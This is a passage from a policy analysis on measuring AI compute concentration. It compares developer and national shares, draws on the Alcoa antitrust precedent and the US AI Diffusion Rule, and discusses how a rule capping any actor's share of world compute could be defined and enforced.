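| All five | 6.13 | 38% | 100% | about 39% |

The 38% depends on the assumed delay. If chips took six months to start running, the deployed total would be about 12 million and the five would have 51% of it. If the total were instead all 20 million chips sold, they would have 31%.

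OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. At the power efficiencies that Epoch AI uses for CoreWeave, 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100 and 2.1 million if every chip were a B300. Those two figures span nearly the whole 90% range, so most of the uncertainty is about which chips OpenAI rents. OpenAI's cloud bill provides a separate check. At $2 an hour, $16 billion rents about 910,000 H100s for a year, which is close to the 900,000 that a fleet would average if it grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million at a constant percentage rate. The main risk is that OpenAI was quoting the power of whole buildings rather than of the computing equipment, in which case the estimate could be up to 30% too high.

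The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, over 70% of OpenAI's, but its cloud bill was reportedly only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. The bill may be smaller partly because Amazon's Trainium2 chips are cheap, and Anthropic may also have added most of its chips late in the year. Outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips among AI labs, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

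The estimates also treat similar work differently. Google DeepMind's figure includes the compute that runs Gemini for Google's business customers, but OpenAI's leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its cloud customers, because OpenAI earns money from those chips but doesn't operate them. Epoch AI thinks including them would add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and 50% at most. A 25% increase would give OpenAI about 2.2 million H100-equivalents and widen its lead over DeepMind from 10% to 38%.

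### One developer against several totals

OpenAI's share varies more than fourfold depending on which AI work the total covers. The R&D rows include half of OpenAI's compute, or 0.87 million H100-equivalents. No other developer publishes its split between R&D and other work, so those splits are assumptions.

| What the total covers | Total (million H100e) | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | 20.0 | 9% |
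| All AI chips deployed | 16.0 | 11% |
| R&D worldwide, if the other four spend half their compute on it and everyone else a quarter | 5.5 | 16% |
| All work by the five developers | 6.1 | 28% |
| R&D by the five, if the other four spend 70% of their compute on it | 3.9 | 22% |
| R&D by the five, if the other four spend 30% of their compute on it | 2.2 | 40% |

Restricting the total to a group of developers multiplies each member's share by the same factor. The five developers use 38% of deployed compute, so each one's share of the group's compute is about 2.6 times its share of the world's. Any of them would have a majority of the group's compute with just over 19% of the world's.

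The choice of total could decide the outcome of a majority test. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind merged their operations, they would use 54% of the five developers' compute but 21% of the world's deployed compute. The 54% also depends on which developers are counted. Epoch AI's figures so far cover only American developers, and they omit the labs inside Microsoft and Amazon, whose compute is unknown. In December 2026 the Institute for Progress put the compute of five leading Chinese developers at about a tenth of their American counterparts'. If those counterparts are the same five American developers and the ratio was the same a year earlier, including the Chinese five would reduce the merged company's share to 49%.

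### Owners and users

Google owns far more AI compute than OpenAI, but its AI lab uses slightly less than OpenAI does. Ownership shows who could eventually decide what a chip does, while use shows who is building or running models on it now.

Combining chips owned and chips used in one total counts some chips twice. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana. Those chips are part of Amazon's 11% of the chips owned and also part of Anthropic's use, which was about 6% of all the chips sold. Adding the two shares gives 17%, but that counts Rainier's 2.5 points twice, as well as the other Amazon chips Anthropic rents.

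The five hyperscalers, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably account for no more than about 75% of the world's AI compute. The hyperscalers own 71%, OpenAI uses 9% and Anthropic uses 6%, but adding these shares to get 86% probably counts most of the compute OpenAI and Anthropic use twice. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Of these suppliers, only CoreWeave is outside the 71%, and its whole fleet is about 4% of the total.

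Some chips could even be counted three times. Microsoft rents compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers, so one chip can have an owner, a middleman and a user. Google rents chips to Meta and rents others from SpaceX. Recording one owner and one user for each chip, and never adding owner figures to user figures, avoids counting the same chip more than once.

A large rental can change companies' shares of the compute in use without changing their shares of the compute owned. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the Colossus 1 deal had been in effect at the end of 2025, Anthropic's share of the five developers' compute would have been 24% instead of 19%, and SpaceXAI's would have been 5% instead of 10%.

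Anthropic may not keep renting most of its compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company's stock market filing includes plans for its own data centers. Owning them would raise its share of compute as measured by ownership, even if it used no more chips than before.

### The United States and China

The choice between counting all AI work and counting only frontier work seems to matter less for countries. The Institute for Progress's 10-to-1 ratio compares leading developers, and its overall ratio for the United States and China is nearer 8 to 1. Parrack puts the American advantage at 9 to 1. Epoch AI's shares give a ratio of about 7 to 1 by location (72% to about 10%) and about 9 to 1 by ownership (at least 77% for American companies and roughly 9% for Chinese ones, including smuggled chips).

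Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad could change these ratios much more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) estimates a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents and stresses that nobody knows the true amount. If the 10-to-1 ratio excludes rented chips, and the five Chinese developers rented all 670,000 H100-equivalents in the low estimate, the ratio would fall to about 5 to 1.

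Adding the lower figure to the chips that Chinese companies own, including smuggled ones, would give China 12% of the world total by use, while adding the upper figure would give it 54%, which is hardly believable. American cloud providers account for about 16 million H100-equivalents, and the five leading American developers use about 6 million. To reach 9 million, Chinese tenants would have to rent almost everything else, leaving very little for other customers or for the cloud companies' own products.

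Renting a chip gives China less power than owning one, because the cloud company can close the account and the US government can order it to. Until that happens, a Chinese developer can train a model on a rented chip just as well as on one in Shanghai. Rented chips therefore belong in China's share if it is meant to measure what China can do now, but mostly don't if it is meant to measure what China could do in a conflict with the United States.

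Chinese models can also run on chips that no Chinese company rents. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure gives these models a platform to spread. Their spread may well increase China's influence. But when an American business runs a Chinese open model, the model's developer can't redirect the chip to other work, so the chip should count toward the American user's share.

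National totals also don't show how each country divides its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that strength in AI depends on the compute in a single project, while the United States and China both spread their chips over many companies and uses. In its scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of it into one national project. If China had pooled two-thirds of the compute its companies owned at the end of 2025, again including smuggled chips, the project would have had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. The United States had 9 times as much compute as China, but its largest project would have had only 1.5 times as much as China's. The United States could respond by pooling too, and its five leading developers would together have had about five times as much as the Chinese project.

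### How quickly chips can change jobs

The case for counting only frontier developers is that other AI work doesn't improve anyone's best model. A company that uses all its chips to rank advertisements is no closer to a breakthrough than a company with no chips. Including those chips in the total makes the leading developers' shares look small, which could hide one developer pulling far ahead of its rivals. This argument would be decisive if chips always did the same work, but many can be switched to other uses.

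A company can switch chips from inference to training mostly through software changes, provided the chips have fast enough connections. OpenAI could roughly double its R&D compute by reassigning every chip that serves customers, though it would lose its revenue. Smaller shifts are common. Outside estimates suggest that Meta split its AI compute about equally between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025. Later that year, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute", and Epoch AI thinks the balance may since have moved well toward frontier work.

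Contracts make it slower to take chips from another company. Cloud customers often sign for several years, and a provider that took its chips back early could face lawsuits and lose other customers. Google, for example, had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, half of them for its cloud business. Without breaking any cloud contract, it could have given DeepMind the other 2 million, on top of whatever the cloud business was already using to run Gemini. DeepMind would then have had at least 12.5% of the world's deployed compute, compared with the 10% it used. To reach 25%, Google would have had to cut off every cloud customer as well as its own search and advertising systems.

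A developer with enough money can get around contracts by paying someone to give up their chips. Anthropic's deal for the Colossus data centers costs up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. A government could override contracts by law. Contracts are also least reliable in the situation that a test of concentrated power is meant to detect, since a lawsuit might not deter a company or government trying to seize control.

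All AI work is therefore the better basis for the main total. Inference belongs in it even if chips never switch between training and inference, because an actor would use its models by running them. Parrack makes this point about AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the military. A total limited to training would also be easy to manipulate, since developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute, and a company close to a limit could describe its reinforcement learning as inference.

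Frontier developers' compute, measured by use, is still worth publishing as a second figure because it can give an earlier warning of concentration. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year. They would pass half in a little over three years, but a count by ownership would show almost none of that rise if they kept renting. Neither company would necessarily have a majority alone, and Epoch AI expects chip production to limit their growth as they approach the world total.

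## How could a majority rule fix its total in writing?

A law against holding more than half of the world's AI compute would need a definition of the total that companies can apply to their own records and a court can enforce. The nearest precedent is an American monopoly case from 1945, in which an aluminum company had 33%, 64% or more than 90% of its market, depending on what the total included.

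### One company, three shares

Alcoa was the only company making new aluminum ingot in the United States. Its ingot competed with imports and with ingot that dealers recycled from old pans, engine parts and factory trimmings. Alcoa also turned much of its own ingot into sheet and other products instead of selling it. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), federal appeals judge Learned Hand had to decide which of this metal to count when measuring Alcoa's market share.

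The opinion gives percentages instead of tonnages, but they are enough to work out rough proportions. If Alcoa's output is set at 100 and was 90% of all new metal, imports were about 11. If it was 64% of new and recycled metal together, the total was about 156, of which about 45 was recycled. For Alcoa's share to fall to 33% when the ingot it used itself is left out, it must have sold about 28 and kept 72. The opinion doesn't mention the combination in the last row of the table.

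| Metal counted | Alcoa | Total | Alcoa's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingot Alcoa sold, imports, recycled ingot | 28 | 84 | 33% |
| All Alcoa's ingot, imports, recycled ingot | 100 | 156 | 64% |
| All Alcoa's ingot, imports | 100 | 111 | 90% |
| Ingot Alcoa sold, imports | 28 | 39 | 72% |

Hand wrote that a share over 90% was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly not enough. The trial judge had used the 33% figure and dismissed the case. The choice of total therefore largely decided whether Alcoa had a monopoly.

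Hand counted the metal Alcoa used itself, because nearly all ingot ends up in some product, and each product Alcoa made and sold reduced other manufacturers' need for ingot. He left out recycled metal, though he agreed that a pound of it displaced a pound of new metal and that it probably limited the price Alcoa could charge. He reasoned that Alcoa had made that metal in the first place, knowing that some would come back to compete with it, and could allow for this when deciding how much to produce. Leaving out recycled metal gave the figure of over 90%.

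The reasoning about in-house metal applies well to custom chips. Every TPU that Google installs is a chip it doesn't need to buy from Nvidia, so TPUs would count even in a study of the chip market. The reasoning about scrap would give the wrong result in a test of power over AI. Every GPU Nvidia has ever sold would count as Nvidia's, although Nvidia can't run a model on a customer's chip.

Critics have attacked the scrap argument because products took so long to return as scrap, 5 to 25 years according to the trial judge. If Alcoa discounted future money at 10% a year, losing a dollar to recycled metal 15 years later would have mattered to it about as much as losing 24 cents right away. Alcoa had some control over that metal, but it was weak.

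Hand's treatment of imports is another weak point. He accepted that foreign producers made much more aluminum than they shipped to the United States, and would probably have sent more if Alcoa had raised its price. The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1981 that once a distant producer sells anything in a market, all its output should count there, because it could redirect the rest. Alcoa's share would have been much lower under that rule. Alan Greenspan, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, objected in the 1960s that the ruling punished Alcoa for being efficient.

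### How competition authorities choose a total now

Authorities in the US and the EU now usually begin with the customers. They imagine that one company controls every product in a group and ask whether it could profitably raise the price by a small amount, often 5%. If too many customers would switch to a substitute, the authority adds that substitute to the group and repeats the test. For AI chips, an authority might start with Nvidia's data-center GPUs and add TPUs if enough buyers would switch to them.

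The 2023 merger guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission allow several measures of a company's market share. Revenue is the usual one, but unit sales can work better when a cheap product replaces an expensive one. Capacity or reserves suit industries where a company's strength comes from its ability to expand quickly. The European Commission's 2024 notice on market definition also starts from sales, and allows capacity or numbers of users where they are more informative. According to the American guidelines, a company's share may understate its importance if the market is defined so broadly that it includes distant substitutes. The same objection applies to adding phones to a total of data-center chips.

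Neither the American nor the European guidelines have a fixed rule for in-house output. According to *Captive Opacity*, an article on the American guidelines, the 1984 version counted a company's production for its own use as part of both supply and demand. The current version counts companies that supply themselves, but only to the extent that including them reflects their competitive significance. The European Commission, in its guidelines on agreements between suppliers and buyers, excludes in-house production from market shares for intermediate goods, but accepts that it can be very important to the wider analysis.

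Since the AKZO ruling in 1991, EU courts have also treated a 50% market share as evidence of dominance, except in unusual circumstances. This supports a majority rule for compute less than it seems to, because the presumption is about harm to customers. A dominant seller harms people by charging too much or supplying too little, whereas a dominant AI developer could be most dangerous when it keeps all its chips for its own use and has no share of sales. A small model on a laptop might also satisfy most of a chatbot's customers, and so belong in the same market, but it would be no match for a million copies of a better model.

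Market shares are a better guide to one danger, that an actor will cut others off from compute, because that danger depends on where else customers could go.

### A rule that used each company's own total

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was meant to control where advanced chips and models went, and it limited shares of AI computing power directly. Companies with the broadest approval could build data centers in many countries without a license for each shipment, but they had to keep most of their compute in the United States and 18 partner countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom.

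BIS attached three limits to this approval. A company based in any of the 19 countries could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside that group, and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. A company based in the United States also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power there. With 5 million H100-equivalents, Google could have placed up to 2.5 million abroad. Up to 1.25 million of those could have been outside the 19 countries, with no more than 350,000 in any single country outside the group.

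Each company's total was the combined processing performance of all the covered chips that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, calculated with the export-control formula that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. Twice a year, each company had to report its chips, including those delivered but not installed, and any that it had lost or resold or that had failed. Each company also had to dispose of old chips in a way that others could verify, so that discarded chips couldn't help anyone exceed a limit.

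Whether a company complied could depend on the formula. Suppose a company had 100,000 H100s outside the 19 countries and 100,000 B300s at home. Measured in 8-bit operations, 28% of its compute would be outside, which is over the limit. Under the rule's formula, which counts a B300's 4-bit speed, the share would be 21%, which is within it.

Because the company knows its own total, a limit of this kind is much easier to enforce than a limit on shares of the world's compute. But the conditions assigned chips to their owners, so they would have missed a company that rented most of its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, would have had almost nothing to report at the end of 2025.

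The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, concluded that the announcement had only suspended enforcement and the rule was still legally in effect. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the rule on November 19, 2026. So there is no record of how companies would have reported their totals or tried to shrink them.

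### Which chips the law covers

The Diffusion Rule took its list of chips from existing export controls. Under the rule BIS published, the main category includes a chip if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the chip's performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is roughly the total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The density threshold stops a designer from escaping the limit by selling several small, fast chips in place of a large one.

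The export controls exempt chips that score between 1,600 and 4,800 if they are not designed or marketed for data centers. Nvidia's RTX 5070 gaming card scores about 1,980 with a chip of about 263 square millimeters, which gives a density of 7.5. It would be in the main category if Nvidia sold it for data centers, but as a gaming card it is exempt. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700, so the exemption doesn't apply to it.

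These thresholds would be a poor basis for a world total. The H20 is a data-center chip, but it scores only 2,368 and has a low density, so it falls outside the main category. Excluding the roughly 1.5 million H20s in China would lower Chinese owners' share at the end of 2025 from 5.5% to 4.5%. The total would include an RTX 5090 in a home computer but not an H20 in a server rack. This is acceptable for export controls, because their purpose is to decide which sales need a license, but a world total has to measure the chips that people use.

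Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limits, and a cap on shares would encourage other designers to do the same. One remedy is to control more than one property of a chip. In January 2026, BIS (2026) began to consider, case by case, applications to sell China certain chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both thresholds, which the B300 exceeds. Another remedy is to put the burden of proof on the maker. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, explains that factories must presume certain advanced chips from designers without approval are for data centers. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

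*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts a treaty to halt work on superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task). The treaty avoids the problem by setting a limit for groups of chips, banning concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A company would gain little by buying weaker chips, since about 107 H20s also add up to 16 H100-equivalents.

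The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed, the rate Scher and colleagues assume when estimating costs, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the higher one. A hundred such groups working together could reach the higher one in about a week if slow connections did not delay them. Limiting the size of each group is therefore not enough, and the treaty would also limit total training and have governments search for hidden chips.

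A limit of 16 H100-equivalents makes sense for a ban on dangerous training, but a majority rule doesn't need one that strict. A thousand groups with 16 each would together hold less than 0.1% of the end-2025 total. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to exclude small-scale compute and to review periodically which technologies they control. For a world total, a regulator could exempt small owners from reporting and add an estimate of what they hold.

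### Who counts as one actor, and on what day

The owner of a company with 54% of the world's compute could divide legal title to it between two companies with 27% each and still direct all of it. The Diffusion Rule covered the simplest case by adding together the compute of parent companies and their subsidiaries. A majority rule would also need to cover companies controlled by the same person, and rivals that agree to pool their chips.

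A company that leases chips can have access to more than half of the world's total while staying below half in both owners' and users' figures. Suppose the world has 100 chips, and a company owns 40, rents 10 of those to customers and rents 15 others from cloud providers. It owns 40% of the total and uses 45%, but it owns or uses 55 chips in all, and it might be able to take back the 10 it has rented out. A cautious rule would count every chip that the company owns or uses, once each. The same chip could then count toward two companies' shares, which would be wrong in a ranking but is acceptable in a limit that applies to each company separately.

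Companies also can't calculate their share of the world's compute from their own records, because they don't know how much their rivals have. A regulator would have to publish the total, and an out-of-date total would overstate a growing company's share. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it grows about 1.6-fold in six months. A company that had 35% in June and grew at the same rate as everyone else would have 56% of the June total by December, although its share of the December total would still be 35%. The regulator should compare a company's compute with the world total on the same day, and should also check between those days so that a company can't time its deliveries or leases around the count.

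### Choosing the total to suit the danger

No single total suits every fear about concentrated compute. The right one depends on what the actor might do.

#### Training a frontier model soon

If the fear is that one actor could quickly train a much better model than anyone else's, the total should contain data-center chips that have fast enough connections for training and that have electricity or will have it within about three months. Each chip should count toward whoever could assign it to a training run in that time. A company's share would then include chips it now uses to serve its own users, but not chips that its cloud customers hold under contracts that run past that time. Arithmetic speed is the best unit for this total.

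A company could shrink this count by calling a training cluster an inference cluster, so the definition should depend on what the hardware can do. A company could also split its sites. If the rule ignored sites below 10,000 H100-equivalents, a company with 100,000 could build 11 sites of about 9,100 each and join them with fast cables. The November 2026 export rule addresses this by adding together data centers that share resources and balance work as a single system. Finally, a developer could own very little and arrange to rent a huge cluster just after the count, so the rule should include any capacity that the developer has a right to use within the three months.

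#### Running many AI workers

An actor that wants millions of AI workers can use slower chips and scattered sites, so this total should include every chip that can run a useful model. A regulator should publish shares by memory bandwidth as well as by arithmetic speed. Each chip should count toward the share of the actor whose workloads it runs.

Splitting is harder to prevent in this case because the sites don't need to be linked. The November rule generally requires a license for covered chips if a data center, or a linked group of them, will supply more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China and certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s or 200 B300s. As Morrison Foerster describes the threshold, a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unlinked data centers, or 14,000 in all, without crossing it. A majority rule should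 add up everything that one customer rents from all its suppliers.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A renter could use that label for chips that also run AI workers, or switch the chips to that work later. The rule covers changes of use, but enforcing it depends on someone noticing them. A simpler majority rule would count recommender chips unless they can do nothing else.

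An actor can also buy a model's output instead of renting chips. The Diffusion Rule let cloud companies sell model access abroad and rent out chips for inference. Counting every customer's queries would be impractical, but a regulator could count the capacity that a supplier reserves for one customer.

#### Denying compute to others

Ownership matters most here, because the owner of a rented chip can refuse to renew the lease. The total should be the compute that outsiders can rent. Suppose a cloud company owns 5 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents and rents out all of them. It owns 25% of the world's compute, but if only 9 million H100-equivalents are for rent anywhere, it owns 56% of what a developer without its own chips can use.

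This total has the same weakness as the total in Alcoa's case. If the cloud company cut off its customers, other owners might rent out chips they had been using themselves, just as foreign producers might have shipped more aluminum. A regulator should estimate how much capacity could come onto the market within a few months and include it in the total.

Companies can also deny compute to others without owning any chips. Hand recounts that in Alcoa's early years, at least three of its contracts stopped power companies from supplying electricity to anyone else for making aluminum. An AI company could sign similar contracts for electricity near good sites, or reserve a chip factory's output for years. Nvidia, which supplied about 65% of the compute in the world total at the end of 2025, could also favor some buyers over others, yet it would have almost no share of this total, which counts chips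 for rent. A rule against denial should cover exclusive contracts and chip supply separately.

A company could hide control more easily through lease terms. It could sell its data centers to an investment fund, lease them back for five years and keep the right to decide who else uses them. The chips should count toward whoever has that right.

#### Outbuilding rivals

An actor's share of existing chips gives late warning that it is expanding faster than everyone else. If an actor owns 40% of the world's stock but receives 60% of new compute, it will own half once the stock doubles. At 2.6-fold growth a year, that takes about nine months. To detect this earlier, the total should be new compute over the next year or two, including firm orders and the electricity to run them.

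Expansion was central to the Alcoa case. The company's output rose almost eightfold between 1912 and 1934, while nobody else in the country produced new ingot. Hand held that nothing had forced Alcoa to keep "doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field". Greenspan's objection is strongest here, since most people want companies to build quickly to meet demand. A high share of new compute is therefore a better reason for a regulator's close scrutiny than for an automatic ban.

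A company can easily disguise its orders by replacing firm ones with options to buy, which commit the seller but not the buyer, or by spreading purchases over several cloud providers that have promised it the chips. It could also make everyone else's share of future compute look smaller by announcing data centers it never intends to build. A regulator should count options that the buyer can exercise within the period, assign promised chips to the final user, and leave out projects that have neither chips nor electricity under contract.
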